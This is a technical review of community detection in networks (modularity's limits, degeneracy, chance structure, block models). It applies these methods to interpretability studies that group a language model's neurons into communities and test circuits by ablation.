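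Repeated runs of one algorithm can hide how much the possible partitions differ. The average density of the groups varied less than half as much across Louvain's partitions as across those from simulated annealing, a slower algorithm that searches more widely. An algorithm that always returns the same partition shows none of this variation.

Degeneracy explains why many shortcuts find high scores but disagree about the communities. Some partitions are still better than others. In the ring, the top-scoring partitions all keep each clique whole and differ only in how they combine the cliques. Good and colleagues expect modularity to work well on small networks with a few clearly separate communities. They also expect other scores to have the same problem, since the argument isn't specific to modularity.

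### Communities in random networks

The chance term in Q is the number of links that a group chosen in advance would contain by accident. But the search compares a huge number of possible groups and keeps the ones that happen to have the most internal links.

Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral (2004) calculated the size of this effect in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*. One of their examples is a network of 200 nodes in which each pair has a 2% chance of a link, which gives about 400 links and no communities. A randomly chosen group containing a seventh of the nodes would have about 8 internal links. But there are so many possible partitions that one typically exists with seven groups of about 36 internal links each. Its Q is 7 × 36 / 400 − 1/7, or about 0.49, which is well above the usual threshold of 0.3 to 0.4 and at least as high as the Q of some networks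 built with real communities.

Guimerà and colleagues conclude that researchers must always compare a network's modularity (Q) with that of random networks. The comparison has to repeat the whole search for communities on each random network, because the search inflates the score. Good and colleagues show that the highest possible Q tends towards 1 as a network gains more communities, so large networks score high almost automatically. One web graph with 118 million nodes scored at least 0.984. They warn that such a value may mean only that the web is very different from a random graph.

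This casts some doubt on the 57 communities in yeast. Maximising modularity inside a community would split it even if its links were random. Comparing each piece with the number of links expected by chance doesn't correct for this, because the pieces were chosen by searching for the split with the highest modularity. The smaller groups may be a mix of real communities and noise.

*Evaluating Overfit and Underfit in Models of Network Community Structure* (2018) tests 11 algorithms on 572 varied networks. It compares how well each algorithm's groups describe the links it was given with how well they predict links it was not given. Modularity maximisation described links well but predicted them poorly, which suggests that its communities partly reflect noise.

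### Why no method is best for every network

Community detection tries to infer the groups that produced a network's links. Peel, Larremore and Clauset (2016) prove in *The ground truth about metadata and community detection in networks* that this problem has no unique solution, because the same network can come from different processes with different true groups. For example, the same links might come from a single group whose members link at random, or from a process that puts every node in its own group and specifies each link exactly.

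Peel and colleagues also prove a no-free-lunch theorem. Averaged over all possible community detection problems, every method is equally accurate, so a method that beats another on some networks must lose to it on others. McCarthy, Chen and Ebner (2019), in *An Exact No Free Lunch Theorem for Community Detection*, found a tiny gap in the proof. Under the original accuracy measure, a method could score slightly above average by always putting all nodes in one group, or always putting each node in its own group. With a corrected measure, the theorem holds exactly, and it also covers other tasks that divide a set into groups.

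The theorem is weaker than it sounds because its average gives equal weight to every conceivable problem, including many that no one will ever meet. As Peel and colleagues point out, a biologist who studies gene networks can do better than average with a method that suits gene networks. But that method needs assumptions about how groups produce links, and its results are only as good as those assumptions.

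In the 1970s the anthropologist Wayne Zachary recorded friendships among 34 members of a karate club that later split into two factions. Researchers often test algorithms by whether they recover these factions. Peel and colleagues scored many two-group partitions of the club with a simple statistical model and found two separate peaks in the scores. The higher peak divides the club into leaders and followers, and the lower one matches the factions. A version of the model that allows some members to have more friends than others comes closer to the factions. If Zachary had recorded only who the club's officers were, the simpler model might have looked better on the same network.

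A mismatch between an algorithm's groups and known labels doesn't necessarily mean the algorithm failed. The labels may be irrelevant to the links, they may describe a different aspect of the links than the groups do, or the network may have no detectable communities. Researchers can be sure of the right answer only when they plant the communities themselves.

### Changing the score

One reply to the resolution limit is to drop the random network from the score. Traag, Van Dooren and Nesterov (2011), in *Narrow scope for resolution-limit-free community detection*, propose the Constant Potts Model, which compares the density of each group with a fixed number γ. In its simplest form the score is

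$$H = \sum_s \left[\,l_s - \gamma \binom{n_s}{2}\right]$$

where $n_s$ is the number of nodes in group *s*, and the expression in round brackets is the number of pairs they form. Merging two neighbouring cliques of five in the ring adds one internal link and 5 × 5 = 25 new pairs. The score changes by 1 − 25γ, so merging pays only if γ is below 1/25. For cliques of *m* nodes the condition is γ < 1/*m*². The number of cliques in the ring makes no difference.

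Traag and colleagues define a score as free of the resolution limit if any set of communities from its best partition remains the best partition when those communities are analysed as a separate network. Modularity fails this test because it merges two cliques in a long ring but separates them when they are analysed alone. The Constant Potts Model passes, and the researchers argue that few other sensible scores can.

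A method can pass the test and still find the wrong communities. With γ at 0.03, the Constant Potts Model would merge cliques of five in a ring of any length. Users have to choose γ, and Traag and colleagues leave open how. In their benchmark tests, they calculated a good value from the communities they had planted, which is impossible for a real network. When they instead set γ to the network's overall density, the results were much worse.

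A single setting may also fail to suit every community in a network. Modularity has a similar adjustable version, in which a resolution parameter multiplies the chance term. Kumpula, Saramäki and colleagues, in *Limited resolution in complex network community detection with Potts model approach*, noted that there was no known principle for choosing the right value. *Limits of modularity maximization in community detection* (Lancichinetti and Fortunato, 2011) shows that there may be no right value. A low setting merges small communities and a high setting splits large ones. In many networks the two ranges overlap, so every setting makes at least one of these errors. One example in the paper contains two cliques of 13 nodes and a larger group in which each node is randomly linked to about 100 others. Once the larger group has more than about 230 nodes, no setting separates the cliques without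 also splitting that group. Changing the size of the rest of the network doesn't help, because it shifts the thresholds for merging and splitting by the same factor.

They then tested adjustable modularity on artificial networks of 10,000 nodes, with planted communities of between 10 and 1,000 nodes. The method misplaced at least 10% of the nodes at every setting, even though the networks were fairly easy to divide, with only 10% or 30% of a typical node's links going outside its community.

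The Constant Potts Model also failed to recover the planted communities in these networks. Traag and colleagues reported good results with it, but the communities in their main tests had between 20 and 100 nodes, and one value of γ can suit a range that narrow. Infomap, an algorithm with no resolution parameter, perfectly recovered the communities in the networks where the Constant Potts Model failed, although it was among the methods that overfitted in the 572-network comparison. Lancichinetti and Fortunato suspect that every method that optimises one score over a whole network, including Infomap, will both merge and split communities. This is a conjecture, but the merging and splitting they measured in modularity is enough to show that adjusting its resolution doesn't solve the problem.

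### Combining many partitions

When a network has many good partitions, consensus clustering can be used to look for what they share. The usual first step is to collect many of these partitions and record, for every pair of nodes, the fraction of partitions that put both in the same group.

The ring shows why this can work. Nodes in the same clique are together in both of its best partitions, while nodes in neighbouring cliques are together in only one. Keeping only the pairs that are together in more than half of the partitions therefore recovers the 30 separate cliques, a division that neither partition gives. In this case consensus resolves the degeneracy and also undoes the merging.

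The consensus depends on an unbiased sample of partitions. If an algorithm had paired clique 1 with clique 2 in every run, the consensus would have merged them and shown complete agreement. Good and colleagues recommend combining partitions but warn that an exponentially large set is hard to sample without bias. Agreement also doesn't prove that a community is real. When they repeated their *Treponema pallidum* test on a random network with the same degrees, its high-scoring partitions agreed more about the largest groups than those of the real network did.

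*Constrained Enumeration Reveals Hidden Optima and Precision-Dependent Degeneracy in Modularity-Based Community Detection* (Morea, 2026) replaces part of the sampling with an exhaustive search. It runs Louvain until new partitions become rare, then uses the pairwise fractions to separate a stable core of nodes from "fuzzy" nodes that change groups. It then fixes the core and goes through the possible assignments of the fuzzy nodes. The search is feasible because there are usually few fuzzy nodes, and those in unconnected parts of the network can be handled separately.

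Morea tested the procedure on a small ring of five cliques, a noisy ring of 50, and a real network of collaborations in the European Union's Horizon research programme. In all three, the exhaustive step found top-scoring partitions that repeated Louvain runs had missed, and in the Horizon network it also reached a higher modularity. The gains in score were small. The more useful result is that the Louvain runs did not correctly show how many partitions shared the best score. However, the search is exhaustive only for the fuzzy nodes, so if every Louvain run merges the same two communities, they become part of the core and the later search can't separate them.

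Morea also rounded the link weights of the Horizon network to two decimal places instead of three. Partitions that had slightly different scores then tied for the best score. If the data are not accurate to three decimals, a single best partition may result from measurement error.

### Asking whether the groups are worth describing

Block models treat community detection as statistical inference. In a stochastic block model, the probability of a link between two nodes depends only on their groups. A researcher can then ask which groups best explain the observed network, and whether they explain it better than no groups at all. Peixoto (2021) calls such methods inferential and contrasts them with descriptive ones such as modularity maximisation. He argues that descriptive methods will often mislead people who use them to infer how a network arose, because these methods do not separate structure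 from randomness.

One way to make the comparison is by description length, the number of bits needed to transmit the network to someone who doesn't have it. For a network *A* and a partition *b*, it is

$$-\log_2 P(A \mid b) \; - \; \log_2 P(b)$$

A network's description length is the number of bits needed to describe the groups plus the number needed to describe the links once the groups are known. As *Urban Boundary Delineation from Commuting Data with Bayesian Stochastic Blockmodeling* (2024) explains, adding groups increases the first number but reduces the second. Groups are worth having only if they save more bits than it takes to describe them.

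The ring and the random network show how this approach differs from modularity. The table uses a simplified code that records each node's group, then specifies which pairs of nodes are linked, given the number of links within groups and the number between them. Real block models use more detailed codes.

| Network | Partition | Q | Bits for the groups | Bits for the links | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
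| Ring of 30 cliques | One group per clique | 0.876 | 736 | 294 | **1,030** |
| Ring of 30 cliques | Pairs of cliques | 0.888 | 586 | 828 | 1,414 |
| Ring of 30 cliques | No division | 0 | 0 | 2,140 | 2,140 |
| Random, 200 nodes | Seven groups | 0.49 | 561 | 2,420 | 2,981 |
| Random, 200 nodes | No division | 0 | 0 | 2,809 | **2,809** |

The shortest description of the ring uses the true cliques. The shortest description of the random network uses no groups, because the seven groups save 389 bits on the links but add 561 bits to the rest of the description. Modularity is higher for the wrong partition in both cases.

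Block models can also miss real communities. *Bayesian stochastic blockmodeling* (2017) describes a resolution limit that makes them miss small groups in large networks, and a nested version of the model designed to deal with it. The paper also discusses a detectability threshold, below which the links contain too little evidence of real communities for inference to recover them. So a network may contain groups even if the method finds none.

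Block models do not remove degeneracy either. Good and colleagues caution that likelihood can produce as many nearly tied divisions as modularity, and the two peaks for the karate club came from a block model. The no-free-lunch theorem implies that the choice of model must remain an assumption, but a block model at least makes the assumption explicit, and researchers can compare the model with alternatives on the same data.

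### Three questions for any grouping method

The failures of modularity suggest three questions to ask about any method that picks groups out of a network, including one that returns circuits:

1. **Does it merge separate groups?** Researchers can plant groups of known sizes and check whether the method keeps them apart, including when the rest of the network grows.
2. **Is its answer one of many?** To find out, they need to collect other answers with nearly the same score, preferably from more than one search algorithm, and measure how much they differ.
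3. **Would it find groups in noise?** They can run the entire procedure on randomised data and see what score it reaches.

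## Dividing a language model's neurons into communities

Before a community detection algorithm can divide a language model's neurons, researchers have to decide what counts as a link between two neurons. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) links neurons that often matter on the same prompts. It then runs the Leiden algorithm on the resulting network, so the known failures of community detection apply directly to its method.

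Most of the team works at the interpretability company Goodfire. The team searched for groups of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 14,336 MLP neurons per layer, without first choosing a behaviour to explain.

### Building the network

The researchers ran the model on ten million prompts. Half came from educational web pages, a quarter from Wikipedia and a quarter from mathematical text, and they added a smaller set aimed at particular behaviours. At the last token of each prompt, they gave every MLP neuron *n* a score:

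$$\text{score}(n) = \left| z_n \cdot \frac{\partial \log P(\hat{y})}{\partial z_n} \right|$$

Here $z_n$ is the neuron's activation and ŷ is the next token to which the model assigns the highest probability. The score estimates how much the log probability of ŷ would change if the activation were set to zero. It resembles edge attribution patching, but uses zero in place of the activation on a corrupted prompt, so the method needs no corrupted prompts and works on ordinary text.

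As a check, the team looked for neurons in layer 18 that earlier researchers had identified as doing addition. The 40 highest-scoring neurons in that layer included 17 of the 28 known neurons for adding numbers, and 14 of the 15 for adding days of the week.

For each prompt, the method keeps the top five neurons in each of the first 30 layers. The researchers left out the last two layers because importance there was spread over more neurons, even on a single prompt.

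Neurons that often make the top five will often appear together by chance. The researchers therefore count the prompts that two neurons share and convert the count into a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which it exceeds the count expected from how often each neuron appears. Suppose two neurons each make the top five on 10,000 of the ten million prompts (invented figures). If they were independent, they would appear together on about 10 prompts, with a standard deviation of about 3.2. If they appear together on 200, the z-score is about 60. The researchers keep a link in the network only if the z-score is at least 8 and the two neurons share at least five prompts.

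Leiden then divides this network using the Constant Potts Model, with z-scores as link weights. Merging two groups raises the model's score if the average z-score between their neurons, counting unlinked pairs as zero, is above the resolution γ. On their own, the two neurons in the example would join at γ = 32 but not at γ = 64. The researchers ran Leiden at six resolutions (32, 64, 128, 256, 512 and 1,024) and pooled the communities. They then removed 17 "always on" neurons, which ranked in the top five on more than 20% of prompts, and discarded communities with more than 128 neurons.

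### Testing communities by ablation

At this point a community is only a set of neurons that tend to matter together. To find out whether it does anything as a group, the researchers zero-ablate neurons in a chosen set of layers and measure the KL divergence between the model's original next-token probabilities and the new ones. They use three tests:

| Test | What they ablate in the chosen layers | KL divergence needed to pass |
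|---|---|---|
| Community necessity | The community's neurons | At least 0.7 |
| Layer necessity | All MLP neurons except the always-on ones | At least 0.7 |
| Sufficiency | All MLP neurons except the community and the always-on ones | At most 0.2 |

If the model was certain of a token, a KL divergence of 0.7 means the token's probability has fallen to about 50%, and 0.2 means about 82%. If the MLP neurons in those layers made no difference to a prompt, any community would pass the sufficiency test. The layer necessity test rules out this case.

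A prompt counts as explained if some community passes all three tests in the same set of layers, which can be a single layer. The tests leave the attention heads, the MLP blocks in all other layers and the processing of earlier tokens intact. So "explained" means that a few neurons can replace the contribution of one or more MLP blocks at the final token, but they still need the rest of the model to produce the prediction.

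### Six neurons for the word after "an"

One community promotes words that begin with a vowel after "an". It passed the tests on 20,339 prompts, 99.7% of which ended in "an". The researchers then sampled 8,000 prompts ending in "an", whether or not the community had passed the tests on them, and examined six of the community's neurons, one each in layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14.

Removing these six neurons changed the predictions greatly, with a median KL divergence of 4.99. After "Diagnostic services play an", for example, the model's top choice changed from "essential" to "crucial". Removing six random neurons left most predictions nearly unchanged. When the researchers kept the six, along with four always-on neurons, and removed the other 86,006 MLP neurons in those layers, the median divergence was only 0.053.

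Removing every MLP neuron in the six layers except the always-on ones did less damage (median 3.15) than removing the six neurons alone, probably because some of the other neurons push towards words that don't fit after "an" and the six neurons normally outweigh them.

To see how the six work together, the researchers took 100 prompts on which the community passes, switched off the other MLP neurons in the six layers (apart from the always-on ones), and tried all 64 combinations of members. Some of the results are:

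| Members kept | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| None | 4.56 |
| Layers 2, 8 and 13 | 2.20 |
| Layer 14 | 0.68 |
| Layers 2, 8, 12 and 13 | 0.65 |
| Layers 5 and 12 | About 0.2 |
| Layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| All six | 0.06 |

The neuron in layer 14 is the strongest on its own, but the model barely changes without it as long as the other five remain. Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting".

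A search for the smallest faithful circuit would probably return only the neurons in layers 5 and 14. Community detection kept all six, because neurons that do the same job tend to matter on the same prompts. This gives it an advantage over the usual discovery algorithms for switching a behaviour off. It also seems to avoid a weakness of gradient scores, which can be close to zero for redundant parts, because a neuron only has to outrank the others in its own layer and even a small score may be enough.

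Redundancy varies. In a seven-neuron community that copies names from earlier in the prompt, removing one neuron in layer 23 raised the mean KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

### How many predictions the communities explain

At the best single resolution, γ = 256, the communities explained 5.7% of about 8.9 million held-out prompts. The best pair of resolutions explained 8.1%, and all six together explained 10.3%. Adding eight more resolutions raised the figure only to 10.4%.

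Coverage depends on how many layers a community must account for and how many neurons it can contain. It is 8.7% if one community must account for at least four layers at once, and 3.3% for at least twelve. With at most 16 neurons per community instead of 128, coverage is 6.7% for a single layer.

The researchers had a language model sort 5,281 of the communities by what they do. It labelled 42% as completing common phrases such as "each other" and 20% as suppressing particular tokens. Only 4% involved retrieving facts, copying or calculating. Grammar communities were 3% of the total but accounted for 15% of the prompts that the sorted communities explained, because a rule like the one for "an" applies often. The researchers warn that some labels may be wrong, but most of the communities seem to handle small details of language, which are much narrower than the skills a developer might want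 to remove.

For about nine prompts in ten, no community passed. The model's predictions on these prompts may depend on many neurons at once. Alternatively, the method may have missed a small group because the data contained too few relevant prompts, the scores failed to identify the right neurons, or Leiden put them in different communities.

### Merging and the choice of resolution

Using several resolutions is a sensible response to the problem Lancichinetti and Fortunato described, in which a single setting merges small communities and splits large ones. The rise in coverage from 5.7% to 10.3% suggests that no single setting suited all of the model's communities. But the pooled communities no longer partition the model, because a neuron can belong to a different one at each resolution. Some of them also do nearly the same thing, so the collection is more like a list of candidate parts.

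The causal tests do little to detect communities that combine separate mechanisms. A community that combined the neurons for "an" with those that close parentheses would pass on both kinds of prompt, because removing it would still disrupt predictions after "an" and predictions of closing parentheses, and keeping it would still preserve them. One actual community of 42 neurons passes on explicit multiplication, prime factorisation and the conversion of kilometres to miles, and we can't tell from these tests whether it contains one mechanism or several.

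The tests are better at detecting splits. With the rest of the MLP neurons in their layers switched off, removing the "an" community's two neurons in layers 5 and 14 gave a KL divergence of 0.65, just under the threshold of 0.7. If Leiden had put those two neurons in a separate community, that community might well have failed the necessity test, because the other four neurons would have compensated for its removal.

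Traag and colleagues had left open how to set γ on a real network. Shilov and colleagues tested all 16,384 combinations of 14 resolutions and chose the combination of six that explained the most prompts. This improves on a pure graph score because a group that is dense in the network but has no effect on the model does not count toward the number of prompts explained. The choice can also be checked on new data. When the researchers repeated the search using only the prompts from which they had built the network, they got the same six resolutions, and coverage was almost identical on those prompts (10.2%) and on held-out ones (10.3%).

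Coverage is still an incomplete score. Leiden proposes every community by optimising the graph score, so coverage can only select from what Leiden finds. Adding a resolution can never lower coverage, so the score rewards more candidates and doesn't penalise duplicates. It also doesn't measure specificity, because the researchers tested a community only on prompts where at least one of its neurons ranked in the top five, and coverage counts successes without subtracting any damage that removing the community does elsewhere.

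### Would another run find the same communities?

Shilov and colleagues do not report comparing partitions from different random seeds. Leiden makes random choices, and many partitions of a network can have nearly the same score, so a second run might return different communities. The similar coverage on old and new prompts shows that one set of communities works on new text, but a different set might work equally well.

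They do report that the results are sensitive to the resolution and to the data used to build the network. Some of this sensitivity comes from the z-scores. With one million prompts instead of ten million, the two neurons in the earlier example would coincide on 20 prompts, compared with 1 expected by chance. Their z-score would be 19, too low for the pair to join at any of the six resolutions. Whether the Constant Potts Model merges two groups doesn't depend on the size of the rest of the network, but it does depend on the link weights, which here grow with the number of prompts.

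A direct check would be to divide the prompts in half, run the whole procedure on each half, and measure how much the resulting communities overlap. Repeating Leiden with different seeds on one network would separate the effect of the algorithm from the effect of the data.

### Chance and the shuffled communities

Modularity can find impressive communities even in a random network, but Shilov and colleagues' link rule makes that failure unlikely. The 30 layers contain about 92 billion pairs of neurons. If every neuron appeared independently of the others, a rough calculation gives fewer than ten pairs with at least five shared prompts and a z-score above 32, the cutoff at the lowest resolution, so the Leiden algorithm would have almost nothing to group.

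Real text is not random, though, so two neurons can activate together on thousands of prompts without taking part in a common computation. One might respond to football and the other to the names of clubs. The causal tests also have many chances to succeed by luck, because the researchers try thousands of communities and, for each one, every run of neighbouring entries in its list of layers. A community with neurons in ten layers gets up to 55 attempts on each prompt and needs only one to succeed.

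Their shuffled baseline addresses both concerns. In a separate comparison based on one million prompts, they took the communities that had explained at least one prompt and randomly swapped neurons between them within each layer. The swaps preserved each community's size and layers, and how often each neuron appeared overall. The 10,000 best real communities explained 9.94% of prompts, compared with 2.91% for the shuffled ones.

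So it matters which neurons are grouped together, and the difference of about seven percentage points is good evidence that many of the groups are real. The baseline of 2.91% is probably not all due to chance. If one neuron produces most of a community's effect, as in the name-copying example, a shuffled group containing that neuron may still pass the tests. However, the shuffle starts with communities that Leiden had already found, so it doesn't show what the full procedure would return on a network with the real structure removed.

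The result of this comparison depends heavily on the links between neurons. When the researchers ranked neurons by how active they were, ignoring the gradient, the communities explained only 2.5% to 2.7% of prompts, slightly less than the shuffled communities did.

### Neurons with more than one job

Leiden puts each neuron in exactly one community at a given resolution. A neuron that contributes to two mechanisms is therefore grouped with only one of them and is missing from the other's community. Pooling communities from several resolutions only partly solves this, because the neuron would have to be grouped with the other mechanism at a different resolution. Shilov and colleagues suggest allowing communities to overlap.

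Even overlapping groups of neurons would miss functions that are separable only along directions that don't align with individual neurons, as in one type of recurrent network that Saha and colleagues studied. A trained search for a better assignment of that network's neurons to two tasks raised the dissociation index only from 0.00 to 0.08, much less than rotating the activation space did, so probably no division of such a network into groups of neurons would do much better. Saha and colleagues also found separate subspaces for syntax and meaning in language models, but they did so by testing which sentences lay close together in each subspace, without ablating anything.

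### Other attempts to find groups

Bigger units have given weaker results. In *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025) looked for communities among weight matrices, such as the matrix that computes one layer's attention queries. They asked ChatGPT which of 53 cognitive skills each question in 174 multiple-choice datasets required. For each dataset, they separately pruned three models from the Llama 2 family and recorded which matrices kept most of their weights. From this they built one network linking skills that depend on the same matrices and another linking matrices that serve the same skills.

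The communities of skills did not match the four categories of cognitive function that the researchers took from psychology: memory, executive function, language and social cognition. The adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for agreement by chance, stayed between −0.05 and 0.08. To group the matrices, the researchers ran the Louvain algorithm 100 times and combined the results into a consensus. The resulting communities had different skill profiles (p < 0.05). But fine-tuning only the matrices in a community on data that matched its skills gave no better accuracy than fine-tuning randomly chosen matrices. Fine-tuning all the matrices worked best.

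That negative result is useful, but the random sets used matrices of the same type from only a layer or two away, which may have similar functions. A whole weight matrix also takes part in so many computations that its lack of specialisation reveals little about individual neurons.

In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. In *Router Prior Bias*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) linked experts that the router often picks together and ran Louvain on every layer to group them into communities. They then trained the Moonlight-16B-A3B model further on mathematics. Training that weakly favoured the original routing preserved the communities and gave 45.8% accuracy on mathematical benchmarks, compared with 29.4% for ordinary training.

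But the communities did not cause the gain. When Lee and colleagues forced the router to follow its old preferences strictly, the communities survived at least as well, but accuracy fell sharply. When they shuffled the preferences within communities and applied them gently, accuracy hardly changed. They conclude that the communities are a "footprint" of gentle training. Another model with the same number of experts, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, did not form clear communities. So a stable community may accompany good performance without contributing to it.

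Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, divided all the neurons of three Qwen2.5 models into groups, choosing the number of groups themselves, between 5 and 20. Their algorithm sorts neurons and text samples at the same time, so that each group of neurons is especially active on its own group of samples, and it favours groups of similar size. They interpreted the groups as modules for programming, mathematics, writing and so on, which split into finer topics when they chose a larger number of groups.

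The groups carry information about topics. With 20 groups in the 7-billion-parameter model, a simple classifier given only each group's average activity identified a sample's category 82% of the time. But k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, reached 79% with groups that varied much more in size, and four other algorithms scored between 77% and 80%. Very different divisions therefore predict the labels almost equally well, which looks like degeneracy. Yu and colleagues compare their method with these algorithms but not with random groups of neurons. Their heatmaps show each group most active on its own samples, but the algorithm maximises exactly that, and running it on noise would produce a fainter version of the same pattern. They also don't ablate the groups to see whether the corresponding skill disappears.

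*The Connectome of a Large Language Model*, by Deng and Jin, has a similar gap. They built networks from features that are active together in two small Gemma 3 models. The features came from transcoders, which are neural networks trained to approximate an MLP block's computation using units that are easier to interpret. Like networks in the brain's cortex, the feature networks had communities and highly connected hubs, and the communities had recognisable meanings. Neither the structure nor the meanings establish what a community does. Shilov and colleagues got poor results using activity alone, which gives some reason for doubt, although they grouped neurons rather than features and used a different procedure.

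The best evidence that groups of neurons match functions comes from a study that grouped tasks rather than neurons. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) studied 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. In six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, they used attribution patching to find the most important 0.1% of MLP neurons for each task, then grouped the tasks by how many of these neurons they shared. When they set the number of groups to four, the groups matched the four domains with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78, far above chance.

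They also tested the neurons causally by ablating the top neurons for one task. This reduced accuracy by an average of 25.9% on other tasks in the same domain and 2.5% on tasks in other domains. The contrast was strongest for language (20.4% compared with less than 0.5%) and smallest in absolute terms for social reasoning (7.9% compared with 2.0%). GPT-2, which can't do the reasoning tasks, showed only a division between language and everything else. This makes it less likely that the four groups simply reflect the vocabulary of the prompts.

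Still, the neurons behind a domain do not form one compact group. Two tasks in the same domain had an average overlap of 12.9%, meaning they shared roughly 23% of their top neurons. Some of this overlap comes from near-duplicates, such as the same addition problems written in digits and in words. Tasks in different domains overlapped by 3.0%, compared with about 0.05% for two random sets of neurons. Han and colleagues' results therefore support specialisation by broad domain, with many neurons particular to one task and a smaller number that serve several domains.

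## One circuit that covers several mechanisms

Han and colleagues scored neurons separately for each task but treated all the prompts within a task alike. Circuit discovery usually does the same. If a model handles some prompts differently from the rest, the search still returns a single circuit, much as maximising modularity can merge two real communities into one.

### Why averaging returns one circuit

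Rai and colleagues point out that the usual procedure averages each edge's scores across prompts without checking whether the model processes all the prompts in the same way. If the model processes some of them differently, the procedure can still return only one circuit.

In an invented example, one model uses edges *a* and *b* on half of the prompts and edges *c* and *d* on the other half. On each prompt, the two edges in use each supply half of the right answer's lead. Another model uses all four edges on every prompt, and each supplies a quarter. Every edge has an average score of 0.25 in both models. Average faithfulness is also the same in both, whichever edges the analyst keeps. Keeping only *a* and *b* gives 0.5, keeping any three edges gives 0.75, and keeping all four gives 1. These averages therefore can't show whether a model uses one mechanism or two.

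Averaging can also hide a rare mechanism completely. If *c* and *d* produce the behavior on only 5% of the prompts, a circuit with only *a* and *b* reaches an average faithfulness of 0.95. An analyst with the common target of 80% would accept that circuit, even though it fails on those prompts.

### Mixing two tasks on purpose

Rai and colleagues tested whether this happens in real models by mixing prompts from different tasks. Besides IOI, they used three tasks:

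- addition
- entity binding, where the model reads something like "The coin is in box A, the pen is in box B. Box A contains the" and should answer "coin"
- sequence completion, where the model continues a repeated list of names

The experiments used GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and left out tasks that a model could not do reliably. Each circuit in the main experiments came from 600 prompts and contained the top 5% of the model's edges.

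In Llama, the arithmetic circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on arithmetic but −0.17 on entity binding, worse than the empty circuit. The entity-binding circuit scored 0.60 on its own task and 0.12 on arithmetic. These scores suggest that the two tasks use different mechanisms, but a single circuit discovered on a 50/50 mixture of the prompts did at least as well as each task's own circuit, scoring 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on entity binding.

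Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% were in both of the separate circuits, 15% were only in the arithmetic circuit, 55% were only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% were in neither. The search had therefore mostly combined parts of the two circuits rather than found a new mechanism that both tasks share.

Because all three circuits have the same number of edges, these percentages also mean that the mixed circuit contains 43% of the arithmetic circuit and 83% of the entity-binding circuit. It does arithmetic as well as the arithmetic circuit does, with less than half of that circuit's edges. The 5% limit therefore probably allowed more edges than arithmetic needed, which left room for another task.

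The table gives some of the other results. The last row is an exception, where the mixed circuit works on only one task.

| Model and scoring method | Tasks | First task's circuit on the second task | Second task's circuit on the first task | Mixed circuit on each task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, EAP-IG | Arithmetic, entity binding | −0.17 | 0.12 | 0.92, 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5, EAP-IG | Entity binding, sequence completion | 0.26 | −0.02 | 1.25, 0.50 |
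| GPT-2 small, EAP-IG | IOI, sequence completion | 0.24 | −0.47 | 0.63, 0.63 |
| GPT-2 small, patching every edge | IOI, sequence completion | 0.14 | −0.15 | 0.84, 0.46 |
| Llama, EAP | Arithmetic, entity binding | −0.13 | 0.02 | 0.71, 0.08 |

Across ten combinations of model and task pair, every mixed circuit found with EAP-IG scored at least 0.46 on both of its tasks. The two tasks didn't need equal shares of the prompts. When IOI made up 30% of GPT-2's prompts, the mixed circuit reached 88% of the IOI circuit's score on IOI, and at 40% it matched that score.

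The pattern held in seven of nine combinations with EAP, the cruder gradient method. Besides the exception in the table, entity binding and IOI in Llama showed no clear mixing, because each task's separate circuit already worked partly on the other task. Rai and colleagues conclude only that discovery can mix mechanisms without faithfulness scores revealing it.

The case would be stronger if ablating the arithmetic-only edges harmed only arithmetic and ablating the binding-only edges harmed only entity binding. That would be a double dissociation inside the mixed circuit. Rai and colleagues report where the edges came from but not the effect of removing each set.

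### Different mechanisms within one task

Even the prompts for a single task may involve several mechanisms. This is a more practical concern than mixing arithmetic with entity binding, which nobody is likely to do by accident. To investigate it, Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of their four tasks, changing the complexity, the sentence structure or the kind of label. For example, one IOI variant has three people instead of two, and another replaces the names with "Person X" and "Person Y".

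They discovered a circuit on each variant and tested it on variants that differed in the same respect. A transfer failed if the circuit scored lower than the target variant's own circuit by more than a noise margin. They estimated this margin by resampling the test prompts, and it was typically about 0.06. Of 136 pairs of variants, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in only one direction and 7 in neither. Entity binding accounts for 101 of the pairs, so the totals mostly describe that task. All nine sequence-completion pairs transferred in both directions.

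The largest failures involved the position of the answer. Rai and colleagues gave Qwen2.5 lists of eight objects in eight boxes, and discovered one circuit on questions about the first box and another on questions about the last. On last-box questions, the last-box circuit scored 0.93 and the first-box circuit only 0.27. But the last-box circuit also worked on first-box questions, where it scored 1.22, compared with 0.80 for the first-box circuit.

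One-way transfer like this is weak evidence of separate mechanisms, because one circuit may just be more complete than the other. Makou and colleagues found an example when they extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a single copying task, using prompts made of rarer or more common words. In the largest model, rare-word circuits reached 92.1% accuracy on common words, but common-word circuits reached only 71.7% on rarer ones. This is probably because the rare-word circuits were larger and included most of the edges in the common-word circuits.

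Edges that appeared for only one frequency band were useful for all of them, although they made the circuits look specialised. In the largest model, adding those edges to a shared core raised accuracy by 0.756 on the band they came from and by 0.733 on the other bands. Makou and colleagues call this "phantom specialization". Their tests did detect a difference in small transformers they had trained to follow two distinct rules, so the tests can find separate mechanisms when they exist.

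Circuit size can't explain the one-way results of Rai and colleagues, because all their circuits have 5% of the edges, but the circuits could still differ in quality. Edge overlap doesn't clearly explain the results either. The median overlap was almost the same for pairs that transferred both ways (0.54) and pairs that transferred one way (0.55), and lower for the seven pairs that failed in both directions (0.45). For comparison, circuits from two halves of the same variant's prompts overlapped by 0.58.

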